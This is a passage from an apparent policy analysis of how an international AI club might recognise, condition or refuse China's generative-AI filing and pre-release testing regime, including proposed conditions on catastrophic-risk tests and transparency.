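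The United States passes the minimum rule only because of federal practice that no statute requires. Without that practice, its scores for independent checking and stopping a release would both fall to 0. Its average would still be about 1.1, but it would fail the minimum rule, as China does. China also gets credit for a practice with little legal basis, the official testing of chatbots. An even-handed club must count such practice for both countries or for neither.

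### Four possible decisions

With full recognition, members would treat a filed Chinese model like one of their own. This would be simple and please Beijing, but a model that nobody had tested for help with pathogens could get the same access as one that had passed such a test. Beijing would also have less reason to add the test. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article about how Beijing might handle a model with exceptional hacking ability, one contributor says the government doesn't seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. The contributor points out that Kimi K3 came out seemingly without close scrutiny.

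A club could instead recognise the CAC's power to stop a release but not China's hazard tests. Members would accept the CAC as the authority to contact about a dangerous Chinese chatbot, but would arrange their own tests before granting access. They could test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but would need the developer's help with closed ones. The main risk is that companies and journalists would report the decision as approval of the whole regime. The CAC's power is also of little use once a developer has published a model's weights.

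Under conditional recognition, members would give Beijing a list of changes and promise access once it had made them. This offers the best incentive to improve the rules, as long as Beijing believes the promise. But Beijing might adopt the wording without serious tests, or members might keep adding conditions for trade reasons.

Refusing recognition is the simplest option and avoids any appearance of approving censorship. China would keep its pre-launch checks, because the CAC runs them for its own purposes, but members would lose a formal way to use them and some of their influence over what the CAC tests. People in member countries could also still download Chinese open-weight models unless their governments banned them.

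The two middle options can work together, with limited recognition now and more as China meets the conditions.

### Partial credit and censorship

Partial recognition need not endorse censorship, but the power to stop a release is harder to separate from politics than a backdoor check is, because the CAC would use that power for both safety and censorship. Lee (2026) raises a related question in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, asking who would exercise the "human control" over AI that Xi Jinping has called for.

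A club could limit the damage by stating that it recognises decisions to stop a release only when they concern catastrophic risk. Members would not have to honour a political ban, and a company that China had blocked over political content could still apply for access abroad. Chinese officials could still present this limited recognition as wider approval.

Asking China to strengthen its checks could also help the Chinese state attack other countries. In one of ChinaTalk's three invented scenarios, the CAC requires companies to assess catastrophic cyber risks and give the government exclusive access to their models. The security services then keep the best model for themselves and use it against weaker countries. Four contributors put the probability of this scenario between 10% and 45%. These are guesses, but the danger is real, because a government that tests models for hacking ability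 also learns which ones it could use for hacking.

Separating the testers from the intelligence services would reduce this danger. Members would have to consider the same separation at home, because the American order of June 2026 lets the director of the National Security Agency, a spy agency, decide which models qualify for the voluntary framework.

### Adding safety policies to the filing system

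Zhang and colleagues propose using the filing system to make Chinese developers adopt frontier safety policies that set protections for each threshold of dangerous ability. For example, a developer might promise to keep a model's weights private if the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

The CAC would approve a filing only if the company had a policy and the model had passed tests for dangerous abilities. The policy would have to include several thresholds above the model's current level, so that the company planned its protections before it needed them. Regulators might require developers to test every new frontier model with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk evaluations and report the results. Regulators could set the thresholds themselves or, as in California, leave them to the companies.

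The proposal relies mainly on existing rules. The safety policy would join the documents that GB/T 45654-2025 lists, and the new evaluations would join the security assessment under Article 17 of the Interim Measures. Zhang and colleagues also cite China's Emergency Response Law, which covers disaster prevention and early warning as well as response. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

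The emergency law supports the aim better than the details, because something would still have to turn general preparedness into a specific duty for AI developers. A revised GB/T standard could do this in practice, but it would remain a recommended standard. Zhang and colleagues accept that a future AI law might be a stronger basis.

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that safety policies work best for dangers we can anticipate and measure, and that companies checking themselves may under-report problems. The record of voluntary commitments is worrying. Eight of the 20 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. They see this record as a reason to make safety policies compulsory. That is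 fair, though a compulsory policy with undemanding thresholds would achieve little.

The proposal also inherits the filing system's gaps, so it might not reach models that a developer used only internally or published abroad.

### Is the release gate already built?

Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could extend the security assessment from content to capabilities with "no new legal theory". It would need only new standards for what triggers a review and what evidence developers must file. The additions would include disclosure of advanced cyber and autonomous abilities, tighter control over changes after retraining or connection to new tools, and limits on who may use a registered model.

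A ChinaTalk podcast with Matt Sheehan and the technology writer Kevin Xu makes a similar point, that Beijing "already has a form to fill out". The episode notes describe releasing a frontier model without warning officials as "very bold and self-destructive behavior". If developers share that view, officials may be able to delay models that the Interim Measures don't cover.

The argument is convincing for public chatbots, although the CAC would still need expert testers and more time for each frontier model. It is weaker for models outside the filing system, and Hogue-Spears expects open-weight releases to be the hardest decision.

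### Conditions a club could set

Specific conditions would be harder to meet on paper than a general demand for "frontier safety". A club could ask for six changes:

1. **A capability trigger.** Developers would have to file any model above a set level of ability, whether or not it could influence public opinion. China could adapt the thresholds in its draft export controls.
2. **Severe-risk tests.** Each model would need separate tests for biological, chemical and cyber attacks and for loss of control, each with its own pass mark. Testers would examine a version with its refusals removed as well as the finished product. The industry ministry's planned benchmark may not be enough, since Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes it as addressing concerns such as data leaks and false answers.
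3. **Coverage of internal use.** A developer would have to notify an authority and complete the tests before its own staff used a frontier model widely.
4. **Tests before the weights come out.** This duty would apply wherever the developer published them.
5. **New tests after major changes.** The rules would define these changes, which would include substantial retraining and access to powerful new tools.
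6. **Evidence that outsiders can inspect.** The CAC would publish the subjects it tests and the number of models it has held back for each type of risk. It would also let foreign assessors read a sample of files in confidence.

The last condition matters because companies publish so little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had published safety results that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had them by launch. The developers may have tested many more privately. The count also goes back to 2021 and includes models that were probably too weak to need such tests, so it is better evidence of how open the developers are than of how dangerous their models are.

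Some conditions are stricter than the members' own laws, particularly California's. A club that included the United States would therefore need to require severe-risk tests there too, or accept a weaker condition for China. It could still treat the tests as essential but be flexible about method, perhaps by accepting quarterly reports on internal models instead of advance notice.

China may meet some of these conditions for its own reasons. Officials announced safety standards in November, but the reports summarised in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) give no timetable for them. A club could still promise to review its decision when the standards are published.

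### Chinese objections to foreign judgment

China could object that it had no part in writing the test. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), China has drafted a guideline on the risks of generative AI with several other countries, in addition to leading work on the 78 standards. China's market regulator calls the guideline the first international standards proposal on governing the technology. This work is only loosely related to catastrophic risk, since 49 of the standards are for particular sectors, such as smart cities, and the guideline responds to risks such as deepfakes and "poisoned" models. But it supports China's claim to a role in writing the criteria. Joint drafting would also make the test harder to dismiss as a trade barrier.

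Beijing might also see the club as an attempt to hold China back. When American AI leaders called for slower frontier development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee. A club that made access to chips depend on its approval would probably provoke similar responses. Li Yan (2026), of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, warns that the concentration of AI power in a few technology giants may intensify geopolitical competition. A test written by the countries where most of those companies are based would do little to ease that worry.

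Another objection is that each country should decide which dangers matter most. Lee describes a September essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, that begins its account of AI risks with political security. Chen warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why foreigners should rank a hypothetical epidemic above a riot that could happen at any time. The club's best answer is that an engineered virus would spread to other countries, which gives them an interest in how China tests its models, whereas a riot in Chengdu is mainly China's concern. The club can take this position without ranking the two dangers.

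The charge of double standards is harder to answer. The United States has no federal law that requires tests for catastrophic risk, and it passes the score sheet's minimum rule only because of voluntary testing and an improvised use of export controls. China could reject a judgment from a country that might fail its own test. The club could respond by publicly scoring its members on the same sheet and giving them the same deadlines to improve.

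Xinhua reported in October that China's commerce ministry says it wants cooperation on AI based on mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit. If inspections were equal and American assessors read the CAC's test files, Chinese assessors could ask to see California's confidential incident reports. Neither government is likely to agree to that soon, partly because each would suspect the other of spying. They could start by sharing less sensitive material, such as test methods and warnings about incidents. According to Lee, the White House announced in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.
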